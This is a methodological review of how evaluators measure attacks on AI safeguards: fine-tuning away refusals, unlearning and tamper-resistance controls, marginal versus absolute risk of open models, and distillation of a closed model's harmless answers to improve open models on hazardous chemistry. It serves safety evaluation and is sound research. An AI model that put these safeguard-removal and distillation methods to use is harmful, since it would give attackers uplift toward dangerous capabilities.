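Each of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 15,632 GPU hours, and the computing contract for all of them cost $476,000. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the control needed roughly 460 times as many GPU hours. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of the attack at around $200. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, needs about a hundred times the compute. Few developers of frontier models would pay for a second pretraining run just to have a control.

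Evaluators should always start with harmless fine-tuning, which takes no more work than the attack. If it restores the model's score on a knowledge test, they can conclude that the model had the knowledge, and they don't need a never-learned model for comparison. If it doesn't, the model may still have the knowledge, because the safeguard may fail only under fine-tuning on the subject it covers. Evaluators can then fine-tune the model on some facts about that subject and test it on others. This requires a well-designed set of questions, and a high recovery rate on the held-out facts is strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

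Invented facts make a never-learned control easy to get, since every model starts without them, but the birthday results show that facts added by fine-tuning can behave differently from pretrained ones. Invented facts are useful for checking whether the questions in T give away the answers in V, but much less useful for predicting how well an unlearning method will work on real knowledge.

Comparing unrelated models is the weakest substitute for a matched control. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests a 1.7-billion-parameter model made safer in pretraining alongside a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a different defence. The models differ in size, developer and training data, so a difference in resistance can't be attributed to pretraining.

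*TamperBench* (2026) is broader, covering 21 open models, nine attacks, and both harmless and adversarial fine-tuning. It tunes the training settings for each combination of attack and model, which addresses much of what went wrong in the evaluations of RepNoise and TAR. Most defences added after pretraining failed against these tuned attacks. Base models and their post-trained versions sometimes differed in resistance, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so results from one model family may not apply to another.

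O'Brien and colleagues have released their matched models, so anyone with a new attack needs only to fine-tune both to test it. This gives a direct estimate of how much the attack data can teach a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A larger model may well learn more from the same data, in which case results from the small control would understate how much the larger model learned from the attack data and overstate how much knowledge it recovered. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

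## 2024–2026: What the attacker could get without the target

Retraining can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to hide in a model's weights, but an attacker gains little from this if the same knowledge is in a library book or in another model that anyone can download. So an attack can pass every control for whether it worked without making anyone more dangerous.

Researchers learned to measure marginal gain mainly in a dispute over open models. Marginal gain is the advantage a model gives an attacker over the attacker's best alternative. People can usually train away an open model's refusals, so the dispute is about how much a model without them adds to what attackers already have.

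### The case for counting only the increase

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that gives out biological information also available on Wikipedia duplicates a risk that society already faces.

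Kapoor and colleagues propose that anyone assessing a risk from open models should name the threat and the likely attacker, establish how much risk and what defences exist without open models, and only then look for evidence that open models add to it. The assessor should also ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increased the risk.

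The framework doesn't always favour releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for non-consensual sexual images of real people. Photo editing had long made such images possible, but open image models let non-experts produce them easily, people had already been harmed, and plausible defences looked weak.

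The first of these judgements concerned the models of early 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list of findings called *Open-weight models*. An October 2026 entry reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone applying the framework now would need to know what the same exploits cost an attacker with older tools.

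Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only risks that someone has already identified.

### The case for an absolute limit

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. In a hypothetical example, models become seriously dangerous at a score of 50 on some test, and the best open model scores 30. A developer justifies releasing a model that scores 33 by correctly saying that it adds only 3 points. The next developer makes the same argument to release a model that scores 36. After seven such releases, the best open model scores 51, although no developer has added more than 3 points.

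If S₀ is the starting score and Sₙ the score after n releases, the increments add up to the whole distance:

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ − S₀

A marginal assessment measures only the risk that a release adds to what is already available, so developers can approve a series of small increases that together reach a dangerous level nobody would have approved at the start. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI raise this concern about their own method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They rely heavily on marginal comparisons but advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

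A danger also doesn't become acceptable just because it exists elsewhere. If one model already gives determined attackers a dangerous capability, releasing a second model with the same capability adds little, but that is a reason to restrict the first. Developers can't do that with open models, because they can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. A release mistakenly judged to add little therefore can't be undone.

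The comparison can also go out of date after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, but argues that a baseline comparison on release day doesn't show how much harm will follow. For example, later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further.

Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that blocking a model takes nothing from attackers who already have an equivalent, but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic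 quoted in the same article, calls this claim overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The two sides would accept different evidence. The marginal side wants a direct comparison in which similar attackers attempt the same task with the target and with the best alternative, or real incidents that attackers could not have caused with older tools. If the results of the comparison are equal, this side concludes that the target didn't add to the risk. The absolute side wants to know whether a model crosses a fixed danger threshold after a determined attempt to remove its safeguards and maximise its ability. They would worry about a model over the threshold even if a rival were equally capable, but a large lead over the rival needn't concern them if both models are far below it.

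Even a fixed threshold usually includes a comparison. To reach OpenAI's "High" level for biology, a model must give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" in creating known threats, meaning uplift relative to what they could do without the model. The disagreement is largely about whether that baseline should stay fixed at its level before language models or be updated with each release. An evaluator can subtract each baseline separately from the same score and report both results.

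### OpenAI's comparison models

Wallace and colleagues used both kinds of comparison before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They played an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They trained the model not to refuse, then trained it further to improve it in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

For biology, they compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse.

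| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Worse |
| Long-form questions about threats | Within noise of all three | Worse |
| New troubleshooting test | Significantly better | Worse |
| Four outside tests, on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing | About equal |

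On the long-form questions, the measured gain depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. That is a very large gain over the released model, but the difference between the fine-tuned version and other open models, whose refusals Wallace and colleagues also got around, was too small to distinguish from noise.

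The comparison with o3 is mostly an argument about absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, so a model that does no better than o3 is probably below it too. But o3 wasn't the strongest closed model for biology at the time, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High. Using a version of o3 without refusals also assumes that an attacker could jailbreak o3 perfectly, which may overstate what an attacker could get from it and understate the marginal gain from gpt-oss.

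The open models are the more natural baseline for marginal gain, but Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune them in the same way as gpt-oss. The same training would probably have improved them, so the comparison probably overstates the gain from gpt-oss. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little, and the paper makes much the same point. The comparison could also understate the gain, because the attack may have been too weak. The training data was limited and the tools were basic, and a real attacker might find a better method that happens to suit gpt-oss.

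The cybersecurity tests used o3 as the only baseline, so they don't measure marginal gain over other open models. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 overall, and extra training helped very little. On the hardest tests, which simulate whole computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints, so those results don't show any difference between the models.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability but doesn't substantially advance the frontier, and they say this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The result is convenient for OpenAI, though the paper reports the weaknesses openly. The evidence from the biology tests supports a small increase in capability much better than it supports no increase.

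### Novices with only the internet

A model can score well on a test without helping anyone carry out an attack. To measure that help directly, researchers give one group a language model and internet access, and give a control group internet access alone. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies that found no significant increase in access to the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, and neither study could test whether people would succeed in a laboratory.

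In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices do better at laboratory work with language models and the internet than with the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful requests.

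To limit the control group to the internet alone, Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models before the random assignment, so the course can't explain a difference between the groups. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

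Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people with language models had completed the tasks, their group would have had the higher rate, at 7.8%.

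The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but the control group's success rate was only 6.6%. They calculate that, at that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment creates. People with language models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

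After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. So language models probably helped, but the trial doesn't establish this, and it can't rule out a gain large enough to matter. The 5.2% and 6.6% success rates are based on only nine successes, so they don't prove that language models give no help.

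The result also depends on how well novices used these particular models. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, since both models and users may improve.

The internet-only group is useful for assessing absolute risk because it represents a world without language models and can serve as a fixed baseline for years. It also shows how much risk existed before language models. Five novices completed the core tasks without one, although the study supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

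An attacker could download an open model as well as use the internet, so the internet alone is the wrong baseline for measuring the marginal gain from attacking a particular closed model. Measuring that gain would require another group with access to the internet and the best open model. The difference between having one language model and having another is likely to be smaller than the difference between having one and having none, so such a trial would need far more than 153 people.

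### Why an open-model baseline needs a date

A new model becomes the best open model every few months, so the marginal gain from an attack changes even when the attack and its target stay the same. Suppose an attack gives somebody unrestricted use of GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, without any loss of ability. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. The table compares that score with those of successive open models.

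| Open model | Released | Score | What GPT-5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 3.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | −1.6 |

The attack works equally well throughout, but by April 2026 the attacker can get the same help from a model that is free to download. GPT-5 no longer has a clear advantage over Kimi K2.6, though the negative figure doesn't prove that Kimi K2.6 is better, because their uncertainty intervals overlap almost entirely. A paper from August 2025 that reports a gain of 4 points over the best open model can still be correct for that date.

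In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the strongest open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or about 8 points on its index. That average doesn't show how long a particular closed model will keep its lead. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out more than eight months after GPT-5.

The lag also depends on the subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity. It compares the open GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the longer estimate weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated attacks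 than short tasks, and it warns against applying either figure to other capabilities.

Later estimates don't show the gap between open and closed models narrowing steadily. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index in October 2026. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved.

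| Published | Source | Subject | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, on models from 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
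| December 2026 | Raschka | General comparison | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a single trend line. But they all show open models matching closed models within months, so a year-old baseline is almost certainly too weak. The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that tighter controls on chips and distillation might put Chinese models up to nine months behind. A longer lag would increase the marginal gain from attacking the newest closed models, even if the attacks got no better.

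Evaluators also have to convert a lag in months into a difference in what an attacker can do. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, Kimi K3, released in July 2026, averaged 17, and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. An attacker with unrestricted use of one of those American models would therefore have completed an average of 17.5 more steps than with GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, and 11.5 more than with Kimi K3 once it was available. The later steps are harder, so the remaining advantage may be larger than 11.5 steps suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, also places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

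An attacker may be better off with an open model even if it scores slightly lower, because scores leave out price, refusals and the risk of losing access. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Refusals barely affected its tests of open models, and nobody can cut off a user who runs the model on private hardware. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so its baseline is probably a little too low.

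An open model may have gained part of its ability from earlier attacks on closed models. Anthropic has accused the developers of the DeepSeek and Kimi models of distilling Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that many believe distillation explains much of the Chinese laboratories' progress, though several of the laboratories dispute this. If this belief is right, attacking a closed model today adds little partly because others have already copied closed models, and subtracting the open-model baseline removes the effect of that copying from the result.

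## 2026: Training an open model on a closed model's outputs

An open-model baseline is easier to build for distillation than for any other attack. The evaluator swaps the closed teacher for an open one, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two students. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that open models improved on hazardous chemistry tasks after training on harmless answers from a closed model with safeguards. They compared this attack with many alternatives, but the main text of their paper doesn't include a comparison with an open teacher. Their controls are good evidence that the closed model's answers caused the improvement, but much weaker evidence that only a closed model could have supplied such answers.

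### What each control rules out

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B as the student and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, both from 2024. A PGR of 0% means the student scored the same as before the attack, and 100% means it matched the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbroken so that it would answer. Figures after "±" are standard errors.

| What the student trained on | PGR (%) | What the run tests |
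|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Starting point |
| The closed model's harmless answers | 38.8 | The attack |
| Chemistry textbooks | −4.6 | Whether public text is enough |
| The same textbooks as questions and answers | −1.7 ± 2.7 | Whether the textbooks failed because of their format |
| The student's own answers | about −1 | Whether the training procedure is enough |
| *Data prepared by a second method:* | | |
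| The closed model's answers on inorganic chemistry | 11.2 ± 3.5 | Whether imitating style is enough |
| The closed model's answers on biology | 16.9 ± 4.1 | The same |
| The closed model's answers on the closest harmless subject | 33.7 ± 3.6 | The attack again |
| The closed model's answers on the forbidden subject | 50.9 | Positive control |

The attack starts from a version of Llama already edited to remove its refusals, so the gain can't come from a drop in refusals. But the edit might have damaged the model, and the attack might only have repaired that damage. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked this on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. On their judge's scale, the original Llama scored 0.87, and the edited version scored 0.81 before the attack and 1.41 after it. The attack added ten times as much as the edit had removed, so repair alone can't explain the gain.

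In the self-distillation control, Llama trained on data it had generated itself. The paper's text describes the gains from this run and the textbook run as "negative or relatively small" but gives no number for self-distillation. An online summary of the work by Kaunismaa and colleagues gives −1.1%. That figure fits the paper's description but is provisional, because the summary misnames a teacher elsewhere. Extra training and practice with the answer format evidently did not help Llama by themselves.

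However, Llama wrote both the training questions and the answers in this control, whereas Claude wrote both in the main run. Better questions could therefore account for some of the difference. Training Llama on its own answers to Claude's questions would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the answers.

Claude's dataset had 9.7 million tokens, the textbooks 14 million, and the self-written datasets 7.1 to 8.9 million, depending on the student. The textbook run did worse than the attack despite having 44% more data. The self-distillation runs had up to 27% less data than the attack, but this is unlikely to matter much. Kaunismaa and colleagues said in a talk on the paper that about 1,000 examples are enough for a significant gain, and the main run used 5,000.

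A negative PGR means the student got worse. One possible reason is that the textbook run trained Llama to continue prose, while the test required it to answer questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore had Llama write a question for each textbook section, with the section as the answer, and trained on 9.6 million tokens of these pairs. The 95% interval for the result runs from about −7% to 4%, so training on the textbooks did not produce a large gain even in question-and-answer format.

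### Style, and a control that should succeed

A student model can learn its teacher's style without gaining its knowledge. If the judge gives higher scores for numbered steps and precise quantities, a student that learns to include them will score higher even when its quantities are wrong. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether style was enough by training Llama on Claude's answers about other scientific subjects, which were similar in length and format. If it were, these answers should have worked about as well as answers on the closest harmless subject, but they gave 7% to 18%, compared with 33.7% for the closest subject.

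The paper concludes, correctly, that imitating style can't account for the whole gain. But the gains from the other subjects are still roughly a fifth to a half of the 33.7%. According to the paper's caption, the attacks "only work with similar domains". The talk's answer to whether other subjects help is closer to the numbers: "Yes, but somewhat less".

The remaining gain could come from style or from general skill that carries over between sciences. According to an appendix, some of the test tasks draw on knowledge outside chemistry, and one draws mainly on biology, which inflates the biology figure, so part of the gain is probably skill. Changing the subject can't separate the two explanations, because the answers keep their style and still teach any general skill they contain. A stricter test would keep the subject without adding Claude's knowledge, for example by having Claude rewrite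 Llama's own answers in Claude's usual style without correcting them.

The positive control used Claude's answers on the forbidden subject itself, filtered to remove overlap with the test, and reached 50.9%. This should be compared with the 33.7% from harmless data prepared in the same way, not the 38.8% from the main run, whose data came from a different procedure. From the 50.9% and 33.7% results, Kaunismaa and colleagues estimate that safeguards that block harmful answers reduce the attack's gain by about a third.

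The positive control also shows that Llama could learn this material by fine-tuning and that the judge could detect the improvement, so the failure of the textbook runs is related to the textbooks themselves.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried a baseline without any training, putting between 3 and 50 of the closed model's answers into Llama's prompt as examples. The best result was 17.5%, with 20 examples, and adding more didn't help. That is 45% of the main result for almost no effort. However, the main run used different data and length controls, and fine-tuning on more similar data reached 49.4%, so the true share is probably nearer a third. Because the examples came from the closed model, this baseline is a lower-effort form of the attack and doesn't show what an attacker could do without that model.

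### Why the answers had to be equally long

Kaunismaa and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge to compare each answer with several reference answers and score it from 0 to 8, where 4 means equally good. Longer answers tended to score higher. On the task where this trend was strongest for Llama, an additional 1,000 characters was associated with a 0.14-point increase, which Kaunismaa and colleagues equate to about 11 percentage points of PGR.

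Without instructions about length, Llama's answers to that task averaged roughly 4,000 characters and Claude's 8,000. A student that learned from Claude only to write twice as much could therefore have shown a PGR of about 44%, more than the measured effect of the attack. This is a worst case from one task, and the trend may partly reflect that better answers tend to be longer. But the possible effect is large enough that no distillation result scored by such a judge should be trusted without a check on length.

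Kaunismaa and colleagues adjusted the instructions until each model's answers averaged about 6,200 characters, then discarded any answer more than 1,000 characters from that target. They also had to control the length of the training data, because after fine-tuning the students mostly ignored instructions about length and wrote answers as long as the ones they had trained on.

Without length control, the same recipe gave a PGR of 33.0 ± 3.5%, slightly below the main run's 38.8%, although one might expect it to be higher. This is probably because Claude's answers also became longer, which raised the top of the scale. A bias in the judge affects all three scores in the formula, so its effect on PGR is hard to predict even when its effect on each score is obvious.

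Matching length also has a drawback, because some long answers score higher for their useful detail and an attacker has no reason to cut them to 6,200 characters. The matched figure is better for deciding whether the student learned anything, but the unmatched figure is closer to what the attacker would get. Evaluators can report both, since the unmatched figure needs no further training unless they also trimmed the training data.

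### How far to trust the judge

Kaunismaa and colleagues checked their judge by paying chemistry experts to compare 120 pairs of answers. They also compared the judge with two simpler methods. One is a rubric that counts expected technical keywords, and the other is a rule that always prefers the longer answer. The second column shows how closely each method's score differences followed the strength of the experts' preferences, where 1 is perfect.

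| Method | Agreement with experts (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a language model | 88 | 0.54 |
| Keyword rubric | 75 | 0.32 |
| Preferring the longer answer | 72 | 0.43 |

The length rule is a blind baseline for judges because it ignores the answer's content. With 120 pairs, each agreement figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the keyword rubric does not clearly beat the length rule on agreement, and the rubric does worse on rank correlation. Without the length rule for comparison, 75% agreement would have seemed respectable.

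Keyword rubrics also favour the teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues built theirs from terms that appeared often in answers by a Claude model without refusals, so a student of Claude can score well by picking up Claude's vocabulary. They tested this with published, expert-checked articles on harmless chemistry. The articles contained about 40% of the rubric's keywords, the same as Llama's answers, while Claude's contained 82%. The comparison judge at least put them in the right order, scoring the articles at 4.6, Claude at 2.6 and Llama at 0.8. For the same student, the attack's PGR on Llama is 61.5% with the keyword rubric and 38.8% with the comparison judge.

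The 88% figure is less secure than it looks. The attack's PGR depends on comparing Llama before and after training, but only 18 of the 120 pairs were of that kind. The experts saw answers to only four of the eight tasks. In the check, the judge compared the two answers directly, whereas in the experiments it compared each answer with reference answers, some of them by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate test, the judge lowered its score for only about half of the errors that Kaunismaa and colleagues had planted in good answers (the rubric caught about a tenth). Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes, but it doesn't remove any preference for answers that resemble Claude's.

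### How the end points move PGR

Llama reached 71.1% after training on answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still marked the top of the scale, so this figure does not measure how much of the gap to Claude 4 Opus Llama closed.

Suppose, using invented scores, that Llama starts at 1.0, the older Claude scores 3.0 and the newer one 4.0. A PGR of 71.1% on the older scale means the student scored 2.42. Measured against its own teacher, the student gained 1.42 of a possible 3.0 points, or 47%. Both figures are valid, but for different purposes. Comparing teachers requires a fixed top score, because otherwise a better teacher would raise the top and could make its student look worse. A fixed top also suits a danger threshold set at a known level of ability. The teacher's own score is the right top for a claim about how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired.

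PGR can also exceed 100% when the top of its scale is fixed. On one of the eight tasks, the student of Claude 4 Opus had a PGR of about 180%. Kaunismaa and colleagues calculate PGR for each task and take the plain average, so a task on which the two models were close counts as much as one on which they were far apart. If all eight tasks counted towards the 71.1% average, the other seven averaged about 56%.

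PGR is also noisiest on tasks where the weak and strong models score close together. If a student improves by 0.1 points, its PGR is 5% when the gap between the two models is 2 points, and 50% when the gap is 0.2. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore keep only tasks where the gap is more than four times its standard error. This filter is strict by ordinary statistical standards, but the PGR can still be imprecise. At exactly four standard errors, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 49% either way, so a measured PGR of 40% could be anything from 27% to 78%, even if the student's improvement were known exactly.

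The paper's standard errors reflect how much the trained student's scores vary from answer to answer, but treat the weak and strong models' average scores as exact. They also leave out the variation from retraining the student with a different random seed, which made a large difference in the fine-tuning evaluations of RepNoise and TAR. A bootstrap would account for the uncertainty in the weak and strong averages. The evaluator redraws the answers of all three models at random, recalculates PGR each time, and reports the spread. Measuring the variation between seeds requires more training runs.

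The filter removes tasks on which the open model was already about as good as Claude, so the average describes only tasks on which Claude had a clear lead. That is reasonable for studying what passes from teacher to student, but an attacker may care about all the tasks. The number of tasks dropped and the raw scores on them should appear next to the average.

### Whether the teacher had to be closed

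Kaunismaa and colleagues infer from the failure of the textbooks and of self-distillation that frontier models "might uniquely enable" this kind of attack. The "might" is necessary because the two controls show only that Llama needed better material than its own answers or these textbooks. They don't test the many sources that fall between those and a closed frontier model.

The textbooks are a weak stand-in for public knowledge. They run from high-school to undergraduate level, and Llama's original training probably included much of the same material. Kaunismaa and colleagues ranked the sections by relevance before making the question-and-answer version, but they needed so much text that they used 7,043 of the 7,722 sections. Specialist literature would be a harder baseline to beat. The comparison judge scored expert-checked articles well above Claude's answers, although the test favoured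 the articles because Kaunismaa and colleagues had written the questions so that the articles were the ideal answers.

The other obvious alternative is an open teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues already had a candidate in DeepSeek-R1, an open model that wrote some of the judge's reference answers.

Their own results suggest that an open teacher could work. The student did better with each newer Anthropic or OpenAI model as its teacher. The researchers warn that the attack will therefore grow as closed models improve, and it probably will. But if the gain depends on the teacher's ability, an equally capable open teacher should produce a similar gain. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by months rather than years, so the closed model's advantage as a teacher may be short-lived.

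Closed models might instead be better teachers than their test scores suggest, perhaps because their developers put more work into clear and complete explanations. The only way to find out is to run an experiment, and results from harmless topics are mixed on how much the choice of teacher matters.

### What harmless distillation shows about teachers

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. The traces came from Google's closed Gemini Flash Thinking model. Their tests of the trained model included AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

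| Model | Problems solved | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8 | 0% |
| After training on Gemini's traces | 15 | 70% |
| The same, with a method that makes it reason for longer | 17 | 90% |
| Gemini, the teacher | 18 | 100% |

Each problem here is worth 10 points of PGR, so one lucky answer visibly changes the result. The last 20 points come from how Muennighoff and colleagues ran the finished student, not from what it learned from Gemini.

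Muennighoff and colleagues later made s1.1, keeping the 1,000 questions and the training procedure but taking the traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They report that it performed significantly better than s1. Without this comparison, the study could have concluded that s1's improvement required a closed teacher. Claude 3.7, another closed model, did worse as a teacher than DeepSeek-R1. Their grader marked 63.0% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions as correct, compared with 53.6% of Gemini's. The selection of questions should have favoured Gemini, if anything, because it gave preference to questions on which Gemini had written long traces.

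Swapping the traces showed that an open teacher did better, which neither self-distillation nor textbooks could have revealed. The swap took little compute, since the original training run had taken 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The result doesn't show that an open teacher would have matched Claude in chemistry, because DeepSeek-R1 was exceptionally good at mathematics for its time and solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against Gemini's 60.0%.

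*Probing to Refine* (2026) reports a similar swap on reasoning tasks. When the open Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced the closed Gemini-1.5-Pro as teacher, the students' results were typically within 1–2% of each other. The paper concludes that the gains come mainly from its training method and not from the closed teacher. The swap supports the claim about the teacher but doesn't show that the method caused the gains, because two competent teachers could also produce equal students under an ordinary training method. Testing that would require keeping the same teacher and changing the method.

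Other studies compare closed teachers only with weaker controls. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on traces from three closed models, and trained a control on questions and final answers without the reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests, averaged over three training runs.

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.76 | 1.01 |
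| Questions and final answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview traces | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On GSM8K, the control makes little difference to the conclusion. On MATH, the student of Gemini gained 11 points over the untrained model but less than 1 point over the control, so almost all of that gain was possible without Gemini's reasoning. The untrained model's scores near 1% also suggest that it was not giving answers in the expected form. Self-distillation would show how much of the rise on GSM8K comes from fixing that, and using an open teacher would show how much depends on the closed models.

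### Running the open-teacher control fairly

The open teacher should first answer the same questions as the closed one, to isolate the effect of the answers. If the closed model wrote the questions, as in the main experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the open teacher should write its own in a second run. This run shows what somebody without any access to the closed model could achieve, because they wouldn't have its questions either.

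The two datasets should then match in both number of examples and total tokens, and pass through the same filters for quality, length and harmful content. Filters can undo the matching if they remove more of one teacher's answers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares teachers for a small text-processing model, and reports a small loss of this kind, with one teacher producing usable output for all 401 training articles and another for 396. If the loss is larger, the evaluator should keep only the questions that both teachers answered usably. The same paper regrades all the students together whenever it adds one, because its judge grades answers in batches and a new student changes every batch. Even so, its scores vary by about 2 points between gradings, so a smaller difference between two teachers is weak evidence that one is better.

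Giving each teacher equal tuning effort is harder to arrange and probably matters more. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the training items with the same closed teacher, and the PGR ranged from 30.4% to 44.2%. Comparing the best of these with a single attempt using an open teacher could have shown a closed-model advantage of nearly 14 points that was due entirely to tuning. Each teacher should get the same number of attempts, and the evaluator should choose among them using questions outside the final test. The judge's reference answers should come from neither teacher, or from both in equal numbers.

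The strongest open model may not be the best teacher. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French developer Mistral reports that its smaller Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher during pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In later training, students did benefit from a stronger teacher. Distillation attacks more closely resemble this later stage, so ability is a reasonable guide, but trying two or three open teachers is safer. Anyone who runs an open teacher can also record its full reasoning, whereas a closed model's provider may release only a summary. *The Distillation Game* found summaries less informative than full traces, though still useful to the student. If the aim is to measure what an attacker would gain from the closed model, the open teacher's student should still train on the full reasoning.

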